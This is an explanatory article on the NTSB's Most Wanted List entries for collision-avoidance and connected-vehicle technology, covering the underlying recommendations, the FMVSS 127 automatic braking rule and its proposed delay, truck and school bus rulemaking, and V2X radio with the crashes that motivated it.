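# Collision avoidance, connected vehicles and driver assistance on the NTSB's Most Wanted List

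## The Most Wanted List and its entries on vehicle technology

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents. From 1990 to 2023 it published the Most Wanted List of safety improvements it was pressing regulators, companies and state governments to make. The entries ranged from aircraft icing to drunk boating. Every edition from 2016 onwards had an entry on technology that helps road vehicles avoid collisions, and the last edition, which the NTSB adopted in 2021, added technology that lets vehicles warn each other by radio.

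Several terms recur in those entries. *Forward collision warning* alerts the driver to an obstacle or a slower vehicle ahead. *Automatic emergency braking* (AEB) brakes when a collision is imminent and the driver has not reacted enough. The NTSB calls both "forward collision avoidance systems". *Connected-vehicle technology*, or V2X, sends radio messages directly between vehicles, and between vehicles and roadside equipment or other road users. *Partial driving automation*, or Level 2, steers and controls speed at the same time, but the driver must supervise throughout. The regulator for these technologies is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the part of the US Department of Transportation that sets vehicle safety standards and orders recalls. NHTSA also runs the *New Car Assessment Program* (NCAP), the consumer testing programme that produces the 5-star ratings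 on new cars.

### What the NTSB can and cannot do

Congress set up the NTSB within the Department of Transportation in 1967 and separated it from the department in 1974. The department regulates much of the transport system, so an accident may expose failings in the department's own work. Congress therefore wanted investigators who were wholly separate from it, according to the NTSB's *2023 Annual Report to Congress*. Five Board members, whom the President nominates and the Senate confirms, vote on the agency's safety recommendations. The Board cannot write vehicle standards or make anyone follow its advice.

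The NTSB investigates only a small share of road crashes. The law requires it to investigate every civil aviation accident, but it chooses among highway crashes. *National Transportation Safety Board* (2020), a report by the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress, counts 77 highway investigations launched from 2014 to 2018, against 992 in aviation, although road crashes account for about 95 percent of US transport deaths. The highway office issued 197 recommendations in those five years, based on close study of a small number of crashes that investigators chose partly because a remedy seemed available.

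Each recommendation's number combines a letter for the mode of transport, the year, and a serial number, so H-17-42 is the 42nd highway recommendation of 2017. The NTSB addresses each recommendation to a named recipient, which may be a federal agency, a state, a manufacturer or a trade association. While the recommendation is open, NTSB staff correspond with the recipient and grade its responses as acceptable or unacceptable. The NTSB closes a recommendation as acceptable if the recipient did what the NTSB asked, did more, or met the purpose another way, and as unacceptable if the recipient took inadequate action or never replied.

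The NTSB can close a recommendation that has not been implemented. It closed 163 recommendations as acceptable in 2023 and 33 as unacceptable, and says that 82 percent of the more than 12,900 it has closed since 1967 were implemented. A recommendation can be closed as unacceptable even if the recipient partly complied. In 2011 the NTSB asked the federal regulator of trucks and buses to ban both handheld and hands-free phones for commercial drivers. The regulator banned handheld phones but replied that it lacked the evidence to ban hands-free ones, and the NTSB closed the recommendation as unacceptable. The time allowed for action can also run out. GAO describes internal NTSB guidance that allows three to five years for most recommendations and six to ten where a legislature or regulator has to act.

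### How the list worked

The NTSB has well over a thousand open recommendations at any moment and cannot campaign for all of them, so it used the list to choose among them. The earlier list was long and specific, with 21 headings in the 2010 edition, according to the NTSB's *Most Wanted List Archive*. Safety+Health's *NTSB to revamp process for ‘Most Wanted’ list* counted 56 recommendations on the old list and described a plan to merge the separate federal and state lists and cap the result at ten issue areas. The cap took effect with the 2011–2012 edition. From then on, each entry was a broad heading. The NTSB's *Most Wanted List* explained that the numbered recommendations illustrated measures that would help but were no longer on the list themselves. A heading could now go beyond the recommendations that supported it, as later happened with vehicle technology.

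The NTSB's process for choosing the ten issues is best documented for the 2019–2020 list, because a 2018 law required the agency to publish its method and GAO to review it. The NTSB published a methodology report in early 2019. Its four investigative offices and its research office each proposed about three issues, and together they sent 15 forward. Senior staff then scored each issue from 1 to 5 on four criteria and multiplied the scores by fixed weights of 4 for potential risk, 2 for outside support, 2 for the likelihood of success, and 1 for the number of open recommendations. The highest possible total was 45, and the threshold was 30. Nine issues reached the threshold, including collision avoidance technology in highway vehicles.

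After that, officials relied on judgement rather than calculation. The communications office dropped distracted driving, although it had passed, because officials thought the agency had campaigned on it enough. The Board put it back. The chairman and two other members wanted ten entries, in part because they worried about how the public would see a list without ten. GAO thought the design sound but found that the NTSB had neither fully documented its choices nor told the public why it considered an issue "ripe for action", which was the list's intended purpose. The NTSB also did no cost-benefit analysis, leaving that to the recipients of its recommendations.

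The agency revised its criteria for the next edition. The NTSB's *Making the Most Wanted List* names four: how well investigations and outside data supported an item, how inadequate action had been so far, how large the risk was, and how much focused advocacy could help. Each office ranked only its own items against one another, so the list did not rank dangers across transport. NTSB officials told GAO that a list based on death toll would have contained only highway issues.

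Once the Board had voted on the list, the agency organised its lobbying around it. Staff wrote an advocacy plan for each entry, and each Board member promoted about two entries in interviews and speeches. Three of the five offices told GAO that this attention from the Board was a key benefit of listing an issue. The NTSB moved to two-year editions in 2017 to give recipients more time. In 2019 it also singled out 46 of the 267 recommendations then behind the ten entries that it wanted carried out within two years. Chairman Robert Sumwalt said at the launch, "We have no power of our own to act" (NTSB, 2019).

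The list had one legal consequence. Section 1135(e) of Title 49 of the US Code required the Department of Transportation to report on what it was doing about the list. *Status of Actions Addressing NTSB Safety Issue Areas* is the department's report for 2017–2018. The department's page on the last edition of the list describes the duty as a report to Congress and the NTSB on the regulatory status of each recommendation. The department did not have to agree with the recommendations. None of the ten recipients that GAO interviewed, including NHTSA, said that the list had influenced its actions. They were already dealing with the NTSB about each recommendation through ordinary correspondence.

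### From "mandate" to "require"

The NTSB began advocating collision warning for trucks and buses in 1995, before any of these entries appeared, as its vice chairman told Congress (Hart (2014), in *Improving the Effectiveness of the Federal Surface Transportation Safety Grants Programs*). From 2007 to 2010 the list carried a forerunner about preventing collisions with "enhanced vehicle safety technology". According to the NTSB staff slides *Prevent Collisions with Enhanced Vehicle Safety Technology*, this narrow entry rested on two recommendations from 2001, H-01-6 and H-01-8. In them, the NTSB asked NHTSA to finish performance standards for collision warning and for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead. The NTSB dropped the entry when it reshuffled the list in 2011.

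Collision avoidance returned to the list in November 2012, when the NTSB announced its priorities for 2013, under its most strongly worded title, "Mandate Motor Vehicle Collision Avoidance Technologies". The NTSB's archived *Most Wanted List* page for 2013 includes lane departure warning, electronic stability control, forward collision warning and automatic braking. The NTSB wanted NHTSA to write standards and then make the equipment compulsory. In a passage that Work Truck quoted, it said the technologies would not reach their potential "until supported by federal rulemaking and related standards".

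The NTSB dropped the entry again in 2014, leaving nothing on the list about collision avoidance in road vehicles. Hart nevertheless testified to Congress that January that the agency's requests for collision warning rules remained open. In 2015 the subject came under a trucking entry, the NTSB's *Strengthen Commercial Trucking Safety* (2015), which called for collision warning, tyre pressure monitoring and other equipment to be "mandated across the entire industry". The list did not cover collision avoidance in passenger cars in either year.

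The unbroken run begins in 2016 with "Promote Availability of Collision Avoidance Technologies in Highway Vehicles", a much softer heading than that of 2012. It followed the NTSB's 2015 study of forward collision avoidance. The complaint was as much about commercial practice as about the law, since some carmakers sold the equipment only on their more expensive models. Board member Earl Weener said at the time that technology "highly effective at reducing rear-end collisions" was often unavailable or not standard (Levin (2016), in *Self-Braking Cars Top NTSB Wish List for 2016*). Later that year, 20 automakers voluntarily committed to fit AEB to nearly all their light vehicles.

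According to Dinh-Zarr's (2017) testimony for the NTSB, the Board announced the 2017–2018 edition on 14 November 2016, including the entry "Increase Implementation of Collision Avoidance Technologies". The goal was now to get the technology into use rather than only to make it available. The Board dropped the words "in Highway Vehicles" because the entry now also covered rail, and it removed the separate rail entry, which had mainly concerned positive train control (a system that stops a train before it can collide or overspeed). *NTSB Updates 'Most Wanted List' of Safety Improvements* (Cullen, 2016) lists the new verb as one of the edition's two notable changes, while the U.S. Department of Transportation counted it among "slight changes in the wording".

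In the 2019–2020 edition, rail again had its own entry, and the collision avoidance entry again covered only highway vehicles. The NTSB's fact sheet titles the entry "Increase Implementation of Collision Avoidance Systems in All New Highway Vehicles", while its archive begins the title with "Install". The entry now applied to all new highway vehicles, including heavy ones. The fact sheet cites figures showing that the equipment was standard on 32 percent of new passenger cars and optional on another 63 percent, while only 15 percent of new heavy truck-tractors had any form of it. The NTSB asked NHTSA to complete standards for commercial vehicles and require the systems on all highway vehicles. It also asked manufacturers to stop selling the systems in expensive option packages, and dealers to explain to buyers what the systems can and cannot do.

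On 6 April 2021 the Board adopted the final wording, "Require Collision-Avoidance and Connected-Vehicle Technologies on all Vehicles", and in 2022 it extended that edition of the list through 2023. In a statement welcoming NHTSA's later proposal on automatic braking, the NTSB dated this demand on its list to 2021. The word "require" does date from then, but the Board had made the same demand of NHTSA more than eight years earlier, using the word "mandate". For collision avoidance, the 2021 wording was mostly a return to an old position, and the Board had already asked for a requirement in the details of its 2019 fact sheet.

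Connected vehicles were the main addition. The NTSB's *Require Collision-Avoidance and Connected-Vehicle Technologies on all Vehicles* argues that radio can detect a conflict around corners and from much further away than a vehicle's own sensors can, and that the two work best together. The NTSB asked NHTSA to restart a stalled rulemaking on connected vehicles.

### The twelve recommendations behind the last entry

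The NTSB's *2021–2022 Most Wanted List of Transportation Safety Improvements and Corresponding Safety Recommendations* lists twelve recommendations under the entry. Nine concern forward collision avoidance, two concern connected vehicles, and one concerns crash data from automated control systems.

| Number | Recipient | Request |
|---|---|---|
| H-13-30 | NHTSA | Set minimum performance standards for connected-vehicle technology |
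| H-13-31 | NHTSA | Once those standards exist, require the technology on all new highway vehicles |
| H-15-4 | NHTSA | Develop and apply tests of forward collision avoidance in passenger vehicles, including at high speed |
| H-15-5 | NHTSA | Complete performance standards and test protocols for commercial vehicles |
| H-15-6 | NHTSA | Rate forward collision avoidance within NCAP's 5-star system |
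| H-15-7 | NHTSA | Once that rating exists, put it on the Monroney label, the window sticker on new cars |
| H-15-8 | Makers of passenger vehicles, truck-tractors, motorcoaches and single-unit trucks | Fit forward collision avoidance, with at least a warning, as standard |
| H-15-9 | The same makers | Once NHTSA publishes standards for automatic braking, fit systems that meet them |
| H-17-37 | Department of Transportation | Define the data needed to understand what automated control systems did in a crash |
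| H-18-8 | NHTSA | Require collision avoidance and AEB on all new school buses |
| H-18-19 | Seven school bus makers | Fit collision avoidance with AEB as standard |
| H-20-1 | NHTSA | Extend NCAP tests to common obstacles, such as traffic safety hardware and crossing vehicles |

Of the twelve requests, nine went to government, eight of those to NHTSA, and three went to manufacturers. Six date from 2015. Three (H-13-31, H-15-7 and H-15-9) depended on NHTSA first producing a standard or a rating. H-15-9, for example, asked truck and car makers to fit braking systems that met a federal standard, but no such standard existed.

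The entry's heading went further than its recommendations. The NTSB made eight requests to NHTSA, and only the two covering connected-vehicle technology and school buses asked it to *require* anything. For cars and heavy trucks, the NTSB asked NHTSA for tests, standards and ratings rather than an AEB mandate, and it asked manufacturers to install the equipment. The entry's web page did urge regulators to require the technology on all highway vehicles, but no numbered recommendation in the set did so. This makes progress hard to score, because NHTSA could have satisfied every request in the table without mandating AEB on any car, and a mandate for cars would not by itself have closed the requests about ratings.

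The other gap is in driver assistance. The set has no recommendation for driver monitoring, meaning sensors that check whether the driver is paying attention, or for limits on where drivers can use Level 2 systems. The NTSB had recommended both after investigating Tesla crashes, and the web page for the entry cites one of those crashes, in Mountain View, California, in March 2018, as an example of why the improvement was needed. The set had changed slightly by December 2022, when the same page also cited a request to the Department of Transportation for a nationwide plan to deploy connected vehicles. NHTSA's table of open NTSB recommendations lists this request as H-22-1, which the department has delegated to NHTSA.

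### Retirement

The NTSB announced on 14 December 2023 that the list would end that year. The chair, Jennifer Homendy, said it had served well "especially in the days before social media", but that without a formal list the agency could "more nimbly advocate" for its recommendations and for new issues (NTSB (2023)). In the annual report for that year, Homendy called the list "born in a different era" and said the agency would instead use Board meetings, hearings and community meetings in the places where accidents had happened. The agency had tried this in June 2023 in East Palestine, Ohio, after a train carrying hazardous materials derailed there. Recommendations that were still open stayed open, with the same numbers and grades.

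In the announcement, the NTSB also listed areas it thought it had improved since 1990. It put positive train control first, then aircraft fuel tanks, seat belts and child seats, and recreational boating. A second group covered fatigue, runway safety, alcohol and drug impairment, hazardous materials, rail tank cars and pipeline leaks. Neither group includes collision avoidance in road vehicles, nor does the similar list of successes on the archive page. In December 2023 no federal standard required AEB on any new car; NHTSA issued one, FMVSS 127, the following year. Positive train control had taken far longer. The NTSB first recommended it in 1970, when by its own account the technology was not yet feasible, and some of the railroads required to install it still had not finished in January 2019.

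## Automatic braking for cars, trucks and school buses

By December 2026 nearly every new car on sale in the United States had automatic emergency braking (AEB), as carmakers had promised in 2016. NHTSA's 2024 standard, FMVSS 127, requires much better systems, but carmakers do not have to comply until 2029, and NHTSA has proposed extending the deadline to 2031. Heavy trucks and school buses still have no federal standard for automatic braking, although the NTSB based its case for the technology mostly on crashes involving vehicles that size.

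### From sensing to braking

An AEB system monitors the road with a camera, a radar or both. Its software identifies the vehicle ahead (and, in newer systems, pedestrians), then measures the distance and how fast the gap is closing. The distance divided by the closing speed is the *time to collision*. A car 30 metres behind another and closing at 15 metres a second would hit it in two seconds. When the time to collision falls below a set level, the forward collision warning sounds and lights up. If the driver does nothing and the time keeps falling, the system applies the brakes. If the driver is braking too gently, the system adds braking force, as the U.S. Department of Transportation explained when it proposed the standard.

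Deciding when to brake is difficult, and it gets harder with speed. If the brakes can slow a car by 9 metres per second every second, a hard stop on a dry road, then to stop short of a stationary car from 25 mph the system must brake about 7 metres away, 0.6 seconds before it would hit. From 62 mph it must brake about 43 metres away, 1.5 seconds before it would hit. At that distance the obstacle looks smaller to the sensors, and the driver may still be about to steer round it. Braking only when a crash is certain would be too late to avoid hitting the car ahead, but braking earlier means sometimes braking hard unnecessarily, with traffic behind. Much of the later argument between NHTSA and the carmakers is about this trade-off.

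### The NTSB's case

The main evidence is the special investigation report on forward collision avoidance that the NTSB adopted on 19 May 2015. It analysed nine catastrophic commercial-vehicle crashes that, in the agency's view, these systems would have prevented or made less severe. According to CCJ's *NTSB recommends collision avoidance systems on all new vehicles*, the crashes injured 90 people, and the NTSB acknowledged that they were not typical rear-end crashes. They illustrate what the technology might do in the worst cases, but nine selected crashes can't be used to estimate how often it would help.

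Transport Topics' *NTSB Calls for Collision Avoidance Systems to Be Standard* reported that rear-end crashes killed about 1,700 people a year and injured half a million, and that the NTSB thought collision avoidance systems could prevent or lessen more than 80 percent of that harm. On its page for the last edition of the list, the NTSB said that warning and automatic braking together could prevent half of rear-end collisions. It credited this estimate to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that car insurers fund, and its sister institute. The two estimates are compatible because the 80 percent includes crashes that would still happen at a lower speed.

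After the study, on 25 June 2015, a truck on Interstate 75 near Chattanooga, Tennessee, reached traffic that had slowed for roadworks. It hit the back of a Toyota Prius at an estimated 78–82 mph, then hit seven more vehicles. Six people died and four were injured, according to the NTSB's 2019–2020 fact sheet, *Most Wanted List of Transportation Safety Improvements*. A year later, in Goodland, Kansas, a truck hit a passenger vehicle, killing several people in it. The truck was already wired for a collision avoidance system, but nobody had installed the device. "It's a shame when you see that technology was there — almost," the NTSB's highway safety director, Rob Molloy, told reporters (Transport Topics' *NTSB Urges Collision Avoidance Tech, Data Recorders in Trucks* (2017)).

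The school bus recommendations draw on a crash in Baltimore on 1 November 2016. A school bus struck a car, crossed into oncoming lanes and hit a transit bus, killing six people. The NTSB concluded that AEB would probably have prevented the school bus from hitting the car. This leaves open what the bus would have done next, and so whether AEB would have saved the six people.

The agency also objected to manufacturers selling automatic braking as an optional extra. It was standard on only four of 684 passenger models in 2014, according to Vehicle Service Pros' *NTSB calls for standard collision avoidance systems*. "You don't pay extra for your seatbelt," NTSB chairman Christopher Hart said (Claims Journal (2015)). Hart also argued against waiting for better systems. Since something better is always on the way, he told the industry, "we must be careful to avoid letting perfection become the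 enemy of the good" (Heavy Duty Trucking).

### Do drivers cause 94 percent of crashes?

The NTSB's case for AEB rested on a broader premise, stated in its 2019–2020 fact sheet: "Drivers—not vehicles—are the cause of most crashes." The agency made much the same argument for the 2021 list, blaming distracted or inattentive drivers for a large share of crashes, according to School Transportation News' *Collision-Avoidance Among NTSB's Most Wanted Safety Features, OEMS Weigh In*.

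The claim that driver error causes most crashes is usually supported with a figure of 94 percent. The figure comes from a survey of crashes between 2005 and 2007, which NHTSA summarised in 2015. Researchers gave each crash one "critical reason", often the last failure in the chain of events, and assigned it to the driver in 94 percent of crashes. NHTSA cautioned in the same summary that the critical reason was not meant as the cause of the crash or as a finding of fault. If a driver brakes too late for a queue hidden behind a badly designed bend, the driver's error can be the critical reason even though the bend's design contributed heavily to the crash. In January 2022 Jennifer Homendy, the NTSB's chair, publicly asked the Department of Transportation to stop using the figure. She argued that it relieved everyone else, including the department, of responsibility for safety.

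Homendy was right about the 94 percent figure, but the case for AEB does not depend on it. AEB helps whenever a driver brakes late or not at all, whatever the reason. Her objection even strengthens the demand for AEB, because it shifts part of the duty from the driver to the manufacturer. The 94 percent figure does not measure how many crashes AEB could prevent. The estimate of one half, which covers only rear-end collisions, is a better guide.

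### What the carmakers promised

IIHS and NHTSA brokered the carmakers' voluntary commitment in 2016, months after the NTSB's study. By 2023, each company was to fit AEB to at least 95 percent of its vehicles weighing up to 8,500 pounds when loaded, and by 2026 to the same share of those weighing up to 10,000 pounds, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026). The NTSB later described the commitment as stricter than it was, writing that the carmakers had promised "exactly what our recommendations asked for", with AEB standard on all new vehicles by 2022. The commitment did not cover heavier trucks and buses, though the NTSB had sent its 2015 recommendation to their makers too.

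IIHS reported on 2 December 2026 that the carmakers had met the final target. Stellantis was the last to do so, with AEB on every vehicle between 8,501 and 10,000 pounds that it built in the year to August 2026. In January 2025, the industry's trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, had described the pledge as covering all new vehicles by 2025 and as already fulfilled (Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Automakers Seek Repeal of Biden Department of Transportation's Flawed Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025)).

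Automakers installed AEB without a mandate, but their pledge set a weak standard for what counted as AEB. The table compares the pledge, as IIHS describes it, with the main requirements in NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024).

| | 2016 commitment | FMVSS 127 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of vehicles up to 10,000 pounds | 95 percent | All |
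| Vehicle ahead | Slow by 10 mph in a test at either 12 or 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both | Avoid contact in tests at up to 62 mph; operate at up to 90 mph |
| Pedestrians | No requirement | Avoid contact in tests; operate at up to 45 mph |
| Deadline | 2023, or 2026 for the heavier vehicles | September 2029 (2031 under NHTSA's proposal) |

A car that approaches a stationary target at 25 mph and brakes to 15 mph before hitting it meets the pledge, because it has lost 10 mph. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so the car hits with (15/25)², or 36 percent, of its original energy. A car also passes if it slows from 25 to 20 mph in this test and from 12 to 7 mph in the other, though it keeps 64 percent of its energy in the faster test. Under FMVSS 127, the same car must not touch the target at all, even from 62 mph, where it carries about six times as much energy as at 25 mph.

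Many cars do far better than the pledge required. In 2024, IIHS replaced its original test with a higher-speed test that adds a motorcycle and a semitrailer as targets, and it reports that manufacturers have responded. But buyers can infer very little about how well a car brakes automatically from the fact that it has AEB.

### The federal standard and the lawsuit

Congress wrote the request for better AEB into law in the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of November 2021. The act ordered the Department of Transportation to set minimum performance standards and to require warning and automatic braking on all new passenger vehicles. NHTSA proposed a rule in 2023 and issued it in 2024. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that NHTSA estimated the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year.

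The rule also requires vehicles to pass two false-activation tests, which check that they don't brake unnecessarily. Vehicles must alert the driver when a fault or a blocked sensor keeps the system from meeting the standard. Manufacturers may not install a switch whose only purpose is to turn AEB off. The rule gives carmakers a standard to meet under H-15-9, the 2015 recommendation that depended on NHTSA acting first.

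Carmakers objected most to the rule against any contact. They asked NHTSA to allow contact at up to 6.2 mph, and to let a car pass if it succeeded in most runs, such as five out of seven. NHTSA refused both requests in November 2024 because it considered avoiding contact altogether achievable and necessary for safety. On energy alone, allowing low-speed contact looks reasonable, since a car that brakes from 62 mph to 6.2 mph before contact has lost 99 percent of its kinetic energy but would still fail.

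The few available tests leave room for disagreement about whether the requirement is achievable. Only one of the 2023 models that NHTSA tested could avoid contact at every speed and in every scenario. The Alliance pointed out that even this car did not avoid contact on every run of the hardest test. It also singled out a test in which two cars travel at 50 mph before the leading one brakes, with a gap between them of as little as 12 metres, or about half a second's travel.

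NHTSA replied that the successful car cost less than the average new vehicle and that its maker had not designed it for the standard. It also cited an IIHS test against a stationary car at 43.5 mph, in which 10 percent of 2023 models and 56 percent of 2024 models avoided the target every time. The law lets NHTSA set standards that force companies to improve their technology, so it did not have to show that existing cars already complied. One cheap car that nearly passes five years early is good evidence that the standard is feasible, but much weaker evidence that every pickup and sports car will pass every time, as manufacturers must guarantee.

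The Alliance sued in the federal appeals court in Washington on 17 January 2025, three days before the change of administration. It said it supported AEB but wanted a standard like Europe's, which allows a system either to avoid a collision or to reduce its severity. Consumer Reports called the lawsuit "profoundly disappointing" (*Auto industry group sues to stop lifesaving automatic emergency braking rule*). A week later NHTSA said it was reconsidering the rule (Insurance Journal's *Trump Administration Reviewing US Automatic Emergency Braking Rule*, 2025). The court put the case on hold that February at the department's request, and it was still on hold in April 2026, when Harris and colleagues described carmakers as "in limbo".

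### The proposed delay

NHTSA responded on 24 November 2026 with a proposal to move the automatic emergency braking deadline for major carmakers from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031, and for small manufacturers from 2030 to 2032. Although the announcement is titled *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, the 2029 date stands unless NHTSA adopts a final rule. The public has 60 days to comment after the proposal appears in the Federal Register.

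NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". NHTSA's early tests of 2025 models for its consumer ratings programme suggest that current systems do not reliably avoid contact at high speed and in low light. The agency also asked for evidence on false braking and on whether the standard is practicable. Those questions concern much more than the date, so the answers could lead to a weaker standard as well as a later one.

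Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an alliance of consumer, medical and insurance groups, called the delay unnecessary. Its president, Cathy Chase, said that 90 percent of new cars already have some form of AEB and that the industry still had three years to comply. She found the decision "particularly confounding" when the same department was speeding up the deployment of self-driving cars, which also rely on automatic braking (Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026)).

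The 90 percent figure is weak support for Chase's argument, because a car can have "some form of AEB" and fall far short of the standard. Her point about time is better. NHTSA's account is also harder to judge than it should be, because the press release gives no pass rates. The rapid progress the agency cited in 2024 was at 43.5 mph, and the trouble it now reports is at higher speeds and in the dark, so both statements may be true. If so, that is some reason to allow more time for the hardest tests, but a weaker reason to delay the whole standard, including the parts many cars can already meet.

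NHTSA's estimate of 360 lives saved a year is not a direct measure of the delay's effect, because new cars replace old ones slowly and some manufacturers will improve their systems before the deadline. But two more years of sales under the old rules would add millions of vehicles that need not meet the standard, and cars stay on the road for a long time.

### Heavy trucks and school buses

Collision warning appeared on commercial vehicles before it reached cars, according to the NTSB, but regulation came to cars first. NHTSA granted a petition from four safety groups for a rule on heavy vehicles in 2015, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation, but did not propose one until 2023, after the infrastructure law had also called for it. NHTSA drew up the proposal with the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates truck and bus companies, and estimated that it could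 prevent more than 19,000 crashes and save 155 lives a year.

Under the proposal, a truck or bus over 10,000 pounds would undergo tests with a vehicle ahead that is stopped, moving more slowly or braking. It would also have to drive over a steel plate and between two parked vehicles without braking by mistake. Hogan Lovells' *NHTSA and FMCSA issue notice of proposed rulemaking requiring AEB systems* explained that owners would not have to fit AEB to existing vehicles.

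The American Trucking Associations, which represents trucking companies, welcomed the plan (Heavy Duty Trucking), but many truck drivers did not. Owner-operators and drivers told the agencies about systems that had braked hard for no reason, according to Overdrive's *Broker transparency, AEBs, EPA emissions* (2026). A false stop in a loaded truck is dangerous, and tests with a steel plate and two parked vehicles cover only a few of the things that might trigger one.

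The agencies took no further action for three years. In July 2026 they said they would issue a revised proposal by the end of that month, but even if they met that date, a final rule would be some way off. The wording of their plan is also less firm than before. According to the text quoted in Safety+Health's *New requirements for automatic braking and electronic logging* (2026), the new notice would seek comments on a proposal to "require and/or standardize equipment performance". The "and/or" leaves room for a rule that sets out how AEB should perform without requiring anyone to install it. Sidley's *The Department of Transportation's 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026) points out that the government's agenda also classes its AEB rulemakings as "deregulatory", which is an odd label for a new requirement on trucks. A performance standard alone might satisfy H-15-5, the NTSB's request on commercial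 vehicles, but not what the list's heading calls for or what Congress asked for.

School buses depend partly on the same rule, since the 2023 proposal also covers buses. After Baltimore, the NTSB asked NHTSA to require AEB on every new school bus (H-18-8) and asked seven manufacturers to make it standard without waiting for a rule (H-18-19). By 2021 their responses varied. IC Bus told School Transportation News that in 2018 it had become the first to make collision mitigation standard, but its general manager also said that the "take rate" had doubled, which suggests that customers could decline it. Blue Bird listed a system from the supplier Mobileye as standard. Thomas Built Buses offered one as a factory option on diesel buses with air disc brakes, and said that mostly larger fleets and contractors were buying advanced safety options. Lion Electric sold driver assistance as an option and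 would not say whether it would become standard.

"Collision mitigation" can describe a system that only warns the driver, which would not meet H-18-19. Even if every system sold under that name is counted as AEB, a school district's buses had AEB in 2021 only if the district had chosen a manufacturer that included it or paid for the option. The NTSB had complained of the same situation with cars in 2015.

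### Ratings for car buyers

The NTSB also tried to promote automatic braking through car buyers' choices. In 2015 it requested high-speed tests, star ratings and a window-sticker label (H-15-4, H-15-6 and H-15-7). A rating would reward good systems, which the pledge could not do because its pass mark was so low.

NHTSA's tests of 2025 models show that high-speed testing is under way, but by May 2026, eleven years after the NTSB asked for a crash avoidance rating on window stickers, NHTSA had still not created one. That month it proposed to put a check mark on its website beside cars that brake for pedestrians while reversing. The mark would be the main way to inform buyers "until a crash avoidance rating is created", according to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Eyes Pedestrian Braking Scores for New Cars* (2026).

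The last request, H-20-1, was for ratings tests with common obstacles. It resulted from the Mountain View crash, in which a Tesla using driver assistance hit a roadside crash barrier. FMVSS 127 does not cover such obstacles. Its tests use pedestrians and a "lead vehicle", which Harris and colleagues define as one ahead in the same lane and facing the same way. A car could pass every test without having to recognise a barrier or a truck turning across its path.

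## Vehicles that warn each other by radio

FMVSS 127 has no test for a truck that pulls out of a side road, and cameras and radar may detect such a truck too late. Radio could give an earlier warning if both vehicles had it. The NTSB asked NHTSA in 2013 to require this connected-vehicle technology (V2X). NHTSA proposed a rule for cars in January 2017, withdrew it in November 2023, and has not replaced it.

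### What the radios send

Each vehicle needs a satellite positioning receiver and a short-range radio. The radio broadcasts a "basic safety message" with the vehicle's position, speed, heading and brake status. It sends the message ten times a second, according to the Associated Press' *NTSB offers new safety recommendations following report on school bus accidents* (2013), so a car at 62 mph moves less than 3 metres between messages. A computer in each receiving vehicle predicts the paths of nearby vehicles and alerts the driver if one is about to cross the driver's path. The computer can also pass the information to the automatic braking system.

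The radios' range was about 300 metres when the NTSB first called for a mandate. A car at 62 mph takes about 11 seconds to cover that distance, whereas an automatic braking system at that speed has to start braking about 1.5 seconds before impact. Radio also works round corners and, according to the NTSB, in any weather. But a radio detects only what is transmitting, so it can't detect a fallen tree or a car without a radio.

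Two radio standards have competed for this use. *Dedicated short-range communications* (DSRC), the older standard, is related to Wi-Fi. *Cellular V2X* (C-V2X) comes from mobile-phone technology, although vehicles still exchange messages directly rather than through a phone mast. Both use frequencies around 5.9 GHz, but DSRC and C-V2X radios can't decode each other's messages. A carmaker that chose the losing standard would have paid for radios that received almost no messages.

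### The crashes behind the demand

The NTSB first took an interest in these warnings after a crash in dense fog on Interstate 40 near Menifee, Arkansas, in January 1995. It asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates civilian use of the airwaves, to speed up its work on frequencies for collision warning. In 1999 the FCC reserved the 75 MHz from 5.850 to 5.925 GHz for transport.

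The two recommendations on the Most Wanted List, H-13-30 and H-13-31, came from a school bus crash near Chesterfield, New Jersey, on 16 February 2012. The NTSB's *School Bus and Truck Collision at Intersection Near Chesterfield, New Jersey* (2013) reports that the bus, carrying 25 children, stopped at a flashing red light and then pulled out in front of a loaded dump truck. The truck hit the bus behind the rear axle and spun it into a pole. One child died and five had serious injuries. The bus driver was short of sleep and taking sedating medicines, and the truck was speeding and overweight and had defective brakes.

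The Chesterfield crash is a limited example of how radio can warn a driver about a vehicle he cannot see. The driver could see about 141 metres up the road from where investigators believe he stopped, and the NTSB concluded that the view did not contribute to the cause. Radio would have helped by alerting a tired man who had failed to notice a visible truck. The NTSB said only that this would "possibly" have prevented the crash, and that the Department of Transportation was still researching crashes as complex as this one.

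The NTSB asked for a mandate while a large federal trial in Ann Arbor, Michigan, was still under way. "It's too early to call for a mandate," said Gloria Bergquist of the Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers, in Insurance Journal (2013). The NTSB answered that starting the rulemaking would speed up development, because manufacturers would give the work priority.

The second crash is a better argument for radio, because the trucks involved already had collision avoidance systems. At about 3:30 a.m. on 5 January 2020, a motorcoach with 59 passengers entered a curve on the Pennsylvania Turnpike near Mt. Pleasant at 77 mph. It left the road, hit an embankment and rolled over across every westbound lane. A FedEx truck hit it at about 21 mph. Then a UPS truck, last recorded at 56 mph, crashed into both. A car and a second UPS truck drove off the road to avoid the wreckage. Five people died, according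 to the NTSB's *Multivehicle Crash Near Mt. Pleasant Township, Pennsylvania* (2022).

None of the three trucks' systems gave an alert. The FedEx driver was already braking, and his truck faced the underside of an overturned coach, which he described as a "black wall". The first UPS truck's radar had been misaligned for six months. The second UPS truck's system was designed to respond only to shapes it recognised as a car, truck or motorcycle. The NTSB concluded that all three impacts were probably beyond what the systems could handle.

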